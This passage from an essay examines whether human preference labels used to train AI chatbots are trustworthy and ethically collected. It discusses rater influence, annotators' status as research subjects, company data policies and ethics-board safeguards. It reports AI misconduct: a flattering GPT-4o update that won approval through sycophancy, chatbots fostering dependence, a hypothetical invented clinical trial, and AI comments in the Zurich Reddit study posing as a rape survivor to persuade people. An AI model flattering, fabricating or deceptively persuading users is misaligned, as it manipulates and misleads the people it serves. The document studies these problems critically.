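| Accurate information changes a user's view | External and causal, but legitimate | Keep | Whether true but one-sided information is legitimate |
| Flattery wins a thumbs-up | External and causal, illegitimate for an adviser, and intentional only if a training incentive can replace intent | Down-weight, or exclude if only one of two answers flatters | Whether influence that nobody intended can make a choice involuntary |
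| Months of companionship raise a user's rating of warmth | External, but with uncertain cause and legitimacy | Re-elicit after a break | Whether the new taste is the user's own |
| An annotator accepts a pre-filled label | External, intentional and often causal, but legitimate towards the annotator | Re-elicit without the suggestion | Whether the label has to be independent |
| A false claim persuades a user | External and causal, and illegitimate if the developer owed the user accuracy | Exclude | Whether the fault lies in voluntariness or in information |

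Preferences changed by accurate information are the easiest to accept as a training signal. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for identifying distorted beliefs exclude cases where the model confirmed a user's correct suspicions, however convinced the user became. The exception is when the information is accurate but one-sided. If a model points out the only error in answer B and leaves out three errors in answer A, the user's switch to A deserves no more trust than if the model had lied.

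A flattered rating still carries some information, because a useless answer would probably have earned fewer thumbs-up even with the same compliment. If people compare two answers that open with the same compliment, and it raises both scores equally, the gap between the scores doesn't change and the comparison is still usable. A comparison between a flattering answer and a plain one is much less trustworthy.

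The accounts of voluntariness disagree about flattery because often nobody intends it to influence the user. The man's click is voluntary under the strict four-condition test, since nobody meant to sway him. It may not be voluntary on Pugh's account if the compliment bypassed his reasoning about the forecast and left him with an approval he wouldn't endorse. If the developer only wants to know whether he enjoyed the exchange, the click is accurate.

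Companionship is the hardest case, and it is partly hypothetical because the warm chatbots' lead in ratings shrank during Kirk and colleagues' trial. But suppose a user does come to rate warmth more highly after several months. Roberts would ask whether the new preference fits the user's values, and Ammann would ask whether the user could have stepped back at any point. The user's own endorsement of the change means little while she still talks to the chatbot every day, so the developer should ask her again after she has spent some time away from it.

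How attached a user is to the AI also matters. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a mildly attached user enjoys the conversations and keeps an independent sense of her own worth. A moderately attached user may prefer the AI to her friends for emotional support, or value its approval more than theirs. A severely attached user may no longer be able to tell her own thoughts from the AI's. The researchers say attachment may make harm more likely, but they don't treat it as harm in itself. A developer could reasonably keep labels from mildly attached users and exclude those from severely attached users when training a general model. But to sort users this way, the developer would need permission to examine intimate conversations.

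The annotator's case is the only one of the five where somebody clearly intended the influence, because a person designed the tool to fill in an answer. Voluntariness also matters least here. She may be content to accept the suggestion, but if the developer wants her independent evidence, her label adds little to the judgement of the model that suggested it. If she is only extending the designers' judgement to more examples, and they agree with the suggestion, they can keep the label.

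Suppose, finally, that a chatbot invents a clinical trial and a user prefers the answer that cites it. Under the four-condition test, her choice may be voluntary but uninformed. Under Faden and Beauchamp's theory, it fails the requirement of understanding. Miller and Wertheimer would consider whether the developer owed her accurate information. Bromwich and Millum might excuse a developer who didn't know about the error, much as they excuse a researcher who sincerely misdescribes a drug. But even if the developer's mistake was honest, training on the label would still reward the model for inventing the trial, so here a training label needs a stricter standard than consent. If the user learns the truth and chooses again, her new choice can replace the old one.

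### Why the boundary moves

Appelbaum and colleagues write that voluntariness "occurs along a spectrum", but a court or researcher still has to decide whether consent counts. A developer often doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision, because it can give a label any weight between zero and one. Kanwal and Tran's constraints also set tolerances rather than outright bans.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes that the more power a system has over how preferences form, the stronger the requirements should be for endorsement on reflection, disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the effects, and independent measures of well-being. This standard would require very little of a spelling checker but a lot of a companion that talks to someone every evening.

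Some defects disqualify a preference label entirely. If a company took someone's data without permission, halving the data's weight in training doesn't fix that. A preference that rests entirely on an invented fact shouldn't get partial weight either. Between these cases and clearly sound labels, there is no natural point at which influence becomes too much, so the cutoff depends on the consequences of a mistake.

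A simple calculation shows how the stakes matter. Suppose using a sound label brings a benefit of 1, using a corrupted label costs c, and p is the probability that a given label is corrupted. Using the label pays on average if

1 − p > p × c, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + c)

If c is 1, as it might be for the tone of a recipe, the label is worth using as long as the risk of corruption is below 50%. If c is 19, as it might be for advice about stopping a medicine, the risk has to be below 5%. In the earlier example, ten of the 80 votes for answer A depended on influence. If that influence was improper, p is 12.5%, which is tolerable for the recipe but not for the medicine. This test is lenient because it treats each error separately, and errors from a shared influence don't average out.

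How much weight a preference label deserves also depends on what it is used for. A user's clicks should count for more in training her own assistant than in deciding how a model treats strangers. But personalisation is also where influence can reinforce itself most directly, because the assistant that changed her taste then adapts to it. Her authority over her own assistant is a good reason to ask her now and then what she wants from it, rather than infer it from her clicks.

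Developers should also be readier to reject a label than courts are to reject consent. Appelbaum and colleagues' high threshold protects people's authority over their own lives, since calling a patient's decision involuntary can take away her right to make it. The man with the café loses nothing if a developer discards his thumbs-up, because he still has his forecast and his plan. This reasoning doesn't apply when a developer has promised to follow the decisions of a representative group, because discarding a member's vote would deny that person a say.

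A lower threshold could also give developers an excuse to ignore people. Suppose a company makes its chatbot colder and long-standing users complain. The company could call them overattached and discard their ratings, while keeping ratings from equally attached users who like the change. To prevent this, a developer should write its rules for discarding ratings before it knows whether the ratings are favorable, and apply them equally to praise and complaints.

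## Are people who give feedback to AI companies research subjects?

AI developers can write their own rules for keeping or discarding ratings. University researchers who collect similar data usually answer to an ethics board, which must approve and oversee research on people. Whether annotators and users get that protection depends more on who collects the data and why than on what happens to them.

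### What US law counts as research

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. It covers only research on human subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) sets out the legal definitions of "research" and "human subject".

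Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living person is also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies them, even without contacting them.

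The terms "intervention" and "interaction" are broad. An intervention can be a blood test or a change that a researcher makes to someone's surroundings. Interaction includes any communication between the researcher and that person. A university researcher who makes a chatbot warmer to see whether people grow attached to it has clearly intervened.

Most private product development still falls outside the rule, because a company that pays for its own work usually isn't bound by it. A company can also argue that it isn't doing research in the legal sense, because a test of which answer style to release is meant to improve one product, not to produce general knowledge. This argument is weaker when the company publishes what it learns, but publishing doesn't bring a privately funded company under the rule. Other laws may apply to particular products, such as medical devices.

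Even at a university, a study of chatbot users might not need a full review. Research that involves harmless tasks and written answers can be exempt if the participants are adults who agree in advance, and if the researchers either can't readily identify them from the records or couldn't seriously harm them by disclosing their answers. But as Kaushik and colleagues stress, researchers can't declare their own work exempt and need an ethics board to confirm it.

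AI researchers often don't mention ethics board review in their papers. Kaushik and colleagues cite a survey of 703 papers that used online workers and appeared at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14, about 2%, described a board's review or exemption. Some of the other teams may have consulted a board without reporting it.

### When annotators are workers

Ethics boards disagree about whether annotators are research subjects. Loyola University's board says a project counts as research on people if the researchers interact with participants, for example through surveys or assessments, and intend to publish the data. Whittier College's board says that asking people about things, products or policies may not count, such as interviewing students about cafeteria menus. If a researcher pays someone to compare two recipes and intends to publish the data, that person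 would be a subject at Loyola but perhaps not at Whittier.

Kaushik and colleagues favor the narrower reading. They distinguish information about a worker from information that comes from a worker. For example, when a worker marks the verbs in a sentence, the researcher learns about the sentence rather than the worker.

Their argument begins with the fact that researchers sometimes label data themselves and sometimes hire people to do it. One team, for instance, paid online workers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team highlighted such passages itself. Since the activity is the same in both cases, the argument goes, either both groups are research subjects or neither is.

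Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for concluding that none of the people who give this feedback are research subjects. First, researchers who label their own data don't seem to be experimenting on themselves. Second, the labels help build a study's tools and aren't the evidence that researchers analyse. Third, if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of a research team would be one, which is absurd.

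In other studies, the workers clearly are subjects. One experiment asked two groups to write questions about a passage. Both groups earned 15 cents a question, and one group earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled an AI model. The researchers compared the groups to learn how the set-up affected people's work. In another study, people wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how their deception varied with age and gender.

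Preference labels are harder to classify, and Kaushik and colleagues don't discuss them. Whether a word is a verb doesn't depend on who labels it, but "I prefer answer A" seems to be information about the person who says it. Coyne's distinction between three jobs for annotators helps classify these labels. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the designers could have done the work themselves, so the symmetry argument applies and the annotators are workers. The same is true if they are providing evidence about, for example, a safe dose of medicine, because the information is about the medicine.

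Annotators look like research subjects when a developer uses their answers as evidence of public opinion. A developer that asks 500 people whether a joke is offensive is then treating them as a sample, much as a medical researcher measures some patients' blood pressure to learn about everyone with their disease. The designers couldn't get this evidence by answering the question themselves. Under Coyne's authority model, annotators resemble neither workers nor subjects, because their judgments are like legislators' votes, and counting votes isn't a study of the people who cast them.

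### When a study also measures the annotators

Suppose a university team hires 400 people to compare chatbot answers and shows half of them an AI suggestion. If the team only uses the labels to train a reward model, it can treat the annotators as workers. If it also analyses how much the suggestions changed people's choices, it is using information about the annotators to learn something general, and they become research subjects. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, who compared annotators with and without AI suggestions, fits this description, as does Wu's, in which people's choices were secretly swapped.

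A team that measures whether its tool's suggestions influence annotators has to deal with an ethics board, but a team that never checks can go on treating them as staff, even though the annotators see the same suggestions either way.

Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who aren't research subjects can still face risks to their well-being and autonomy, but they would leave those risks to employment law and workplace-safety rules rather than call every worker a subject. That makes sense for low pay or for disturbing material, such as the offensive chatbot replies that one research team paid workers to provoke. It works less well for influence, because labour law mainly covers how employers treat workers, not whether a labelling tool has changed a worker's opinions.

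A team could also avoid review by splitting a study that would need it into two parts. In the first, the team collects labels, removes the annotators' names and analyses only the answers. This part may not need review because nobody analyses information about the annotators. In the second, the same team or another one uses the anonymous records to study the annotators. This part may not need review either, because nobody interacts with the annotators or can identify them.

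Kaushik and colleagues illustrate the gap with public datasets written by online workers. The teams that collected the data released it with anonymous worker numbers, which other researchers later used to train models that could predict which worker had written an item. Kaushik and colleagues don't accuse anyone of planning this to avoid review. In AI research, one group often collects data for many others to use, and people think of new questions afterwards.

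They propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that researchers who plan to publish data that others could use to study the workers would need approval before collecting it. A team could still split a study without releasing anything, so they also suggest that boards consider a series of related studies together. Reviewing a series is harder because researchers can't list questions they haven't thought of yet. For example, a team might collect comparisons in spring to train a model and only wonder in autumn whether the model had changed the annotators' taste.

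### What chatbot users agree to

Users give permission through a company's terms and settings, rather than by taking a job or joining a study. Two recent reviews found that those settings usually favour using their data for training.

King, Klyman and colleagues examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. Most dated from May 2025, but the researchers also included a change that Anthropic announced that August. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon was thinner, because its written policies didn't mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot itself. Businesses' data was usually excluded unless they chose to share it.

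In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that training on consumer chats was the norm, though DeepSeek's public documents didn't clearly explain how its default or its opt-out worked.

Opting out of training had different consequences on each service. ChatGPT users could opt out and keep their chat history. Gemini users who opted out through the main setting, "Keep activity", also stopped the service from saving their chats, which made it harder to return to earlier work. Anthropic kept Claude users' data on its internal systems for 30 days if they opted out and for up to five years if they didn't, unless they deleted a conversation sooner. Christakis argues that people choose less freely when opting out means losing basic functions.

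He also found that a single thumbs click could override an opt-out at OpenAI and at xAI, the company behind Grok. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation when people who have opted out rate an answer. X explains the exception for Grok on its help pages. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar exception, as does their European version (2025). Google, in terms it updated in October 2026, also uses feedback from people who have turned off "Keep activity".

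| Company | Use of consumer chats for training | After opting out | If an opted-out user rates an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed unless the user opts out | No training on new conversations | May train on the entire conversation |
| Anthropic | Allowed unless the user opts out | No training on new chats, except those flagged for safety review | Will use the rated material for training |
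| Google | Allowed while "Keep activity" is on | No use of future chats to improve AI models | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| X (Grok) | Allowed unless the user opts out | No training on the user's exchanges with Grok | May train on the conversation and related data |

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* refers to users who "choose to allow" the use of their chats, but the company's terms permit training unless users opt out. Christakis notes that Anthropic showed existing users the training setting when it asked them to accept new terms, and shows it to new users at sign-up, which makes it easier to find than most such settings. When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using stored chats in future training, but they remain in training that has already begun and in finished models.

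A user who clicks thumbs-up presumably wants the company to learn something from the rating, but may not realize that the click releases the whole conversation for training, even after an opt-out. Suppose the man planning a café has opted out. He spends an hour telling a chatbot about his debts and his marriage, then gives a thumbs-up to its help with a spreadsheet formula. The company can now train on what he said about his debts and his marriage too. Christakis says users in this position unknowingly consent again, one conversation at a time, and recommends that companies stop letting a click silently override an opt-out.

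Removing names helps, but it doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. King and colleagues cite news reports about contract workers who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations and routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from transcripts the workers shared.

In Europe, companies don't necessarily claim that users have consented to training, because consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data under the European Union's data protection law. Google relies on "legitimate interests" when it uses chats to improve its models, and asks for consent only for certain features, such as using people's voice recordings. Users can object, but Google doesn't need their agreement first. So Google may be legally allowed to use their data without anything a medical researcher would recognise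 as consent.

Agreeing to let a company train on a conversation also doesn't mean agreeing to be experimented on. Anthropic reserves the right to use feedback to "conduct research" and "study user behavior", as well as to train models. A user who has read this knows that research may happen, but not what a given study will test or whether it will change how the chatbot responds to her.

### A reviewed experiment and a product test

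*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with an ethics board's approval. The researchers asked 981 consenting participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They gave the model written instructions to make the two voices behave differently. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that harms well-being.

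People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 minutes with text. Those who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This doesn't show that longer use caused the harm, because people chose how long to talk. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. But the risks being studied were serious enough that a review seems reasonable.

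A month after the study appeared, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew because it flattered users. It had first tried the update on some users in an A/B test. Like the study, that test changed how a chatbot behaved towards people and measured how they responded. OpenAI's published account of the test doesn't mention an ethics board, and people normally don't know when they are in a routine product test.

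Some of the difference in treatment makes sense. Fang and colleagues asked people about their loneliness and gave some of them personal topics to discuss, such as what they were most grateful for, while a product test may collect only clicks and usage data. But the personality change in the A/B test wasn't obviously milder than the engaging voice in the study, and ordinary users may include people too distressed to volunteer for a study. Only one project had a board's approval, most likely because it involved a university and aimed to publish general findings.

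### Facebook's experiment on emotions

People had argued about this difference long before chatbots. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users by holding back some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, or some that contained negative ones. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

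Many people were furious, mainly because Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Two of its three authors had worked on it at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. In a later expression of concern, the journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but said that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

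This resembles the gap that Kaushik and colleagues describe, in which one organisation intervenes and another helps analyse the data. State law can be stricter; Maryland, for example, extends the federal requirements to all research on people, whoever pays for it. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken that law. A company could still reply that an ordinary product test isn't research as the law defines it.

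The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer defends experiments like Facebook's in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She describes what she calls the A/B illusion. Few people object when a company imposes practice A on everyone without evidence that it works. But when the company gives A to half its users and B to the other half to find out which is better, people complain that it is treating them as guinea pigs, even if they would have accepted either practice on its own. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and those choices were affecting their moods. Some people thought cheerful posts made readers feel worse about their own lives, while others thought cheerfulness spread. Without a comparison, nobody could tell which kind of feed was better for users.

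Meyer and her colleagues later reported evidence of this reaction from 16 studies with 5,873 people in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital wanted to remind doctors of safety steps, either on a badge or on a poster. People objected more to a random comparison of the two than to using either one for every patient. Other researchers doubt that the reaction is so general. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than the worst of the practices it compared.

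Meyer's argument applies well to the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had skipped the A/B test, it would have exposed everyone to the flattering model without trying it on a small group first. Anyone who objects to the test should object at least as strongly to an untested release. Requiring full review for every small comparison could also encourage companies to stop running comparisons, or to stop publishing what they find.

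But her argument assumes each practice would be acceptable on its own. If a company told a chatbot to make lonely users dependent, giving that version to only half of them wouldn't justify it. The test also has to reveal something that matters to the people involved. Facebook measured the words people wrote, which are at least weak evidence of their moods. OpenAI's test measured approval and usage, which favoured the flattering model.

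After an A/B test, someone can look at the results and reject the version that won, but when a company trains directly on clicks, the results go straight into the next model. Meyer gives a good reason to compare two chatbots before choosing one, but not a reason to treat whatever people approved of as a sound guide for training.

### Europe's consent rule for real-world tests

The EU AI Act has its own consent rule for tests on people, which applies to private companies whether or not they take public money. Article 60 lets developers test the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III in real conditions before putting them on the market. The list includes systems for screening job applicants, grading students, assessing people's credit and assisting judges.

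A developer must submit a testing plan to a national market surveillance authority and can start testing once the authority approves it. In some countries, the developer can also start if the authority hasn't replied within 30 days. A test can normally last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. These safeguards apply in addition to any ethics review that other laws require.

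Article 61 requires participants' informed consent before the test. The developer must clearly explain what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can refuse or leave without giving a reason, and those who leave can have their personal data deleted. The developer must record their consent and give them a copy. The exception is law enforcement, where asking for consent would make some tests impossible.

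Ordinary chatbots mostly fall outside this rule. A general assistant that helps with letters and recipes isn't on the high-risk list, even if it might change what its users want. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote. Article 60 also concerns tests done before a product goes on sale, but companies run many of their A/B tests on chatbots that people already use. The rule could apply to the same underlying model if a developer adapted it to grade exams and wanted to test it on real students before releasing it.

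Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but the proposed delay didn't cover these two articles on testing, which are in a different chapter.

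## What do ethics boards require that alignment pipelines lack?

A company not bound by the Common Rule can still compare its practice with the rule's requirements. Researchers, like AI developers, want something from the people they study, which makes them poor judges of how they treat those people. The rule therefore gives someone else part of the decision about that treatment.

### What a board checks before and during a study

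The current US rule, published in the eCFR, requires a board of at least five people. At least one must work mainly outside science, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, even through a close relative. Members with a conflicting interest in a project can't take part in its review, except to answer the board's questions.

The board reviews a study before it starts, and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it hasn't. Researchers need the board's approval to change a study later, unless participants face an immediate hazard. Without this rule, a team could get approval for a mild study and then run a harsher one.

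Board members weigh the risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of what the researchers expect to learn. A risk that is reasonable in a study of severe depression may be unreasonable in a study of which greetings people prefer, because the findings matter much less. Researchers must also keep the risks as low as a sound design allows and choose participants fairly, so that the burden doesn't fall on whoever is easiest to recruit.

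Researchers must give people enough time to decide whether to consent, and must minimise "the possibility of coercion or undue influence". They have to begin with the facts most likely to help someone decide, and they can't ask participants to give up legal rights. They must also explain that people can refuse or leave without losing anything they were otherwise entitled to. This matters most when the researcher has other power over the participant, as a doctor does over a patient who needs another appointment. Where appropriate, researchers also promise to share new findings that might change someone's willingness to continue. In a month-long chatbot study, that could mean telling participants in the second week that others were becoming dependent on the chatbot.

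Some people are more exposed to pressure, including children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making, and people with little money or education. The rule requires additional safeguards in studies likely to involve them, but leaves researchers and boards to devise those safeguards. For instance, a hospital might have someone other than the patient's doctor ask for consent.

Boards approve studies based on predicted risks, and those predictions may be wrong. The research plan must therefore include, where appropriate, a way to monitor the data to keep participants safe. At least once a year, boards recheck most studies that needed a full board meeting. They can send someone to observe a study, and they can halt it after unexpected serious harm.

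These protections against undue influence cover the decision to take part. They don't require participants' later answers to be free of influence, and a study of persuasion would be impossible if they did. A board approved Fang and colleagues' study, which gave some people a chatbot with an emotionally engaging voice. A board can therefore be right to approve a study even if nobody should train a model on the preferences collected in it.

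### Studies without consent or full disclosure

A board can waive consent altogether. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets five conditions for the general waiver:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use information that identifies people, they couldn't practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The waiver won't harm participants' rights and welfare.
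- Whenever appropriate, researchers will give participants more information afterwards.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard could weaken as people use AI more. If flattering chatbots become part of daily life, a researcher could argue that a month with another one poses only everyday risk, even though people worry about that everyday exposure.

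Researchers sometimes ask for broad consent, a general permission to store identifiable information and reuse it in later studies. If someone refuses, an ethics board can't waive consent for those uses. Chatbot users have less protection. Christakis found that a single click on thumbs up or thumbs down can override an opt-out from training at OpenAI and xAI.

The rule also allows some deception. Brief, harmless experiments can skip full review even if researchers mislead participants about the purpose, but only if the participants agree beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. For other deceptive studies, a board must waive or alter the consent requirements under the five conditions. Researchers then have to debrief participants, or tell them afterwards what really happened, only "whenever appropriate".

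The 2017 version of US psychologists' professional code is stricter. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. They may never deceive participants about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

Debriefing also lets researchers learn which preferences people keep after being told of an attempt to steer them, as Salvi and colleagues did in their bookshop experiment. A developer who never tells users about such an attempt doesn't learn which choices those users would have changed.

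### What AI developers have published

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek around the end of 2025. The technical documents contained little information about how the companies protect individual users. None of the four websites named the person or group accountable for responsible AI.

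OpenAI's documents covered sycophancy, emotional dependency and an expert council on wellbeing. The company created the eight-member council after the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into child safety. Google's documents described tests for child safety and mentioned ethics reviews. A notice on the American Psychological Association's *Editorial Fellow* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of the association's Center for Behavioral Science and AI.

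Expert advice can make a product safer, but an adviser has less power than an ethics board, which must approve the studies it oversees before they can go ahead. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' misgivings.

The same comparison included questions to chatbots about their makers' policies. According to GPT-4o, OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in. According to GPT-5, it may do so unless they opt out, which matches the company's published policy. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own systems, so these answers are better evidence of what users may hear when they ask than of what companies do. A researcher who gave volunteers GPT-4o's answer would have misinformed them about how their data would be used.

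The table compares each protection with the closest published practice. "Absent" means a company's own terms or statements show that the protection is missing. "Not publicly documented" means neither the four-company comparison nor the companies' statements on training and feedback describe the protection. A company may still provide it privately or describe it in another document.

| Protection | What boards require | Closest published practice | Gap |
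|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prior review | A board with at least one outside member approves the study before it starts | Google mentions ethics reviews; OpenAI uses expert testers and has a wellbeing council | Not publicly documented: an outsider who can stop a test or a training run |
| Risks weighed against benefits | Low risks, in proportion to the benefits and the knowledge gained | OpenAI and Google discuss psychological and social harms to users | Not publicly documented: any weighing of risks to the people who supply ratings |
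| Consent with minimal pressure | Clear information and time to decide before the study | Privacy settings and terms of service | Absent for many consumer chats: training is allowed unless the user opts out |
| Freedom to refuse or stop | No penalty and no loss of other benefits | Opt-outs from training | Partly absent: opting out through Gemini's main setting also stops it saving chats, and rating an answer can override an opt-out at several companies |
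| Safeguards for vulnerable people | Additional protection against coercion and undue influence | OpenAI's council and its work on emotional dependency | Not publicly documented: special treatment of vulnerable users' ratings in training |
| Monitoring | Safety checks during the study, and power to halt it | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days; Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations | Partly present, but an outside power to halt is not publicly documented |
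| Debriefing | More information afterwards, whenever appropriate | OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update | Not publicly documented: telling individual users which tests they were in |

Paid annotators may have better protection than users, since an employer can train them, explain the task and set limits on disturbing material. Contracts and annotation guidelines would show whether annotators have this protection, but companies rarely publish them.

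### Influence on the people who judge the model

The lack of independent review matters more for chatbots than for many other products because a chatbot can persuade users to rate it more highly, while a blood-pressure drug can't lower a patient's reading through persuasion. The chatbot's developer then treats the higher ratings as evidence of quality and has a commercial reason to accept them.

OpenAI decided for itself whether users' approval justified releasing the GPT-4o update. Nobody outside the company had to ask whether flattery had produced that approval. The rule for ethics boards would bar a member from reviewing a study by a researcher who had given him a gift. A user whose business plan the model has just praised is in a similar position, but his rating still counts in full.

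An outside checker would need to know whether the raters had talked with the model they were judging, whether the labelling tool had shown them suggestions, and how their ratings compared with those of people exposed to neither. Without access to the data, an outsider can't use any statistical method to check for influence, and a developer with access may prefer not to check.

Companies sometimes investigate themselves candidly, as Anthropic did when its researchers studied how users rated disempowering conversations. But Anthropic chose to publish the results. Outsiders can't know how many companies have run similar studies, or what the unpublished ones found.

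### Taking back a preference

Suppose the woman who uses an assistant to write to her sister decides to write her own messages again. Over the past year she has given a thumbs-up to hundreds of finished drafts. She can change how she uses the assistant today, but her old ratings have already helped train it.

To remove the effect of the ratings, the company would have to delete them, train a new reward model on the remaining data, and retrain the language model using the new scores. Any other model that had learned from the language model's outputs would also need retraining. An ordinary opt-out does far less. Anthropic's, for example, doesn't affect models that have already been trained.

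Research ethics offers limited help here because participants who withdraw from a study can't always have their data deleted. *Guidance on Withdrawal of Subject*, which the US health department (HHS) issued in 2010 and says still reflects its general thinking, confirms that participants can leave at any time. Researchers must then stop contacting them for the study and stop gathering identifiable information about them. But researchers may keep and analyse the data they already have, provided that the approved plan covers the analysis. They may agree to delete it but don't have to. In drug trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, data from before the withdrawal must stay in the study database, according to NIH, the US medical research agency.

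Such data is worth keeping because removing it can make a drug look much safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 patients suffer a side effect and ten of those 20 leave the trial. The side-effect rate is 20% with everyone's data, but about 11% (10 of 90) if the data from those ten is removed.

A developer that keeps old labels is therefore doing something medical researchers sometimes do too, but it uses the data differently. A trial's record of a side effect remains true after the patient has left. The woman's ratings were also true when she gave them, but the company used them as a reason for the model to behave in a certain way, and she no longer accepts that reason. She may still be happy for the company to study what she used to like, as long as it stops treating her old taste as guidance.

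Psychologists must let participants withdraw their data after learning of a deception, because the participants agreed to take part without knowing what was happening. By analogy, a user who gave a high rating because of a fact the assistant invented has a stronger case for withdrawing it than one who has simply changed her mind.

Deletion wouldn't fully repair the data, though. In the earlier example, ten people's switch from answer B to answer A raised the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.39. If all ten withdraw, the vote becomes 70–20 and the gap is still ln(70/20), or about 1.25. It returns to 0.85 only if they can change their votes back to B. A right to correct a label would therefore be more useful than a right to delete it.

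Neither right helps people who never notice the influence. Retraining a large model immediately after each request would also cost a lot of money and change almost nothing, since each request covers only one person's clicks. A developer could reasonably collect corrections and apply them the next time it trains a model, if it told users about the delay.

### What an ethics board would miss

Requiring AI companies to use ordinary ethics boards would close only some of these gaps. Suppose a university team asks 400 volunteers to compare answers from a flattering chatbot. The volunteers understand the study, receive fair pay and can leave at any time. A board could easily approve the study, but the next model trained on the volunteers' comparisons could still learn to flatter people.

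Under the approval criteria, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This limit makes some sense, since a board shouldn't block a study because its members dislike where the findings might lead. For preference data, a board would probably consider the 400 volunteers but not the millions of people who later use a model trained on their answers.

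Anonymous records can fall outside the rule too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that some commentators doubt anonymity still protects people enough, because AI makes it easier to identify them. It lists as open questions for policymakers whether the rule should apply when researchers reuse identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether its protections are sufficient.

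Models can also be updated faster than a board can review them. A full review requires a meeting with a majority of the board present. Cursor has released new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours. At that pace, a board that met weekly would have more than 30 versions to consider at each meeting, and approving one version would give it little evidence that the next was acceptable.

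### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Review can also fail to protect participants. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them.

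The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* describes more than 1,700 AI-written comments posted from over a dozen accounts. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor or as a Black person opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers also used AI to search people's earlier posts for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, so it could tailor its arguments to them. Neither the users nor the forum's moderators knew about the experiment.

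iAfrica reported that the researchers falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. In their draft findings, the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. Those marks closely resemble preference data. A developer who trained a model on them would reward whatever changed people's minds, including invented life stories.

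The draft also said that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

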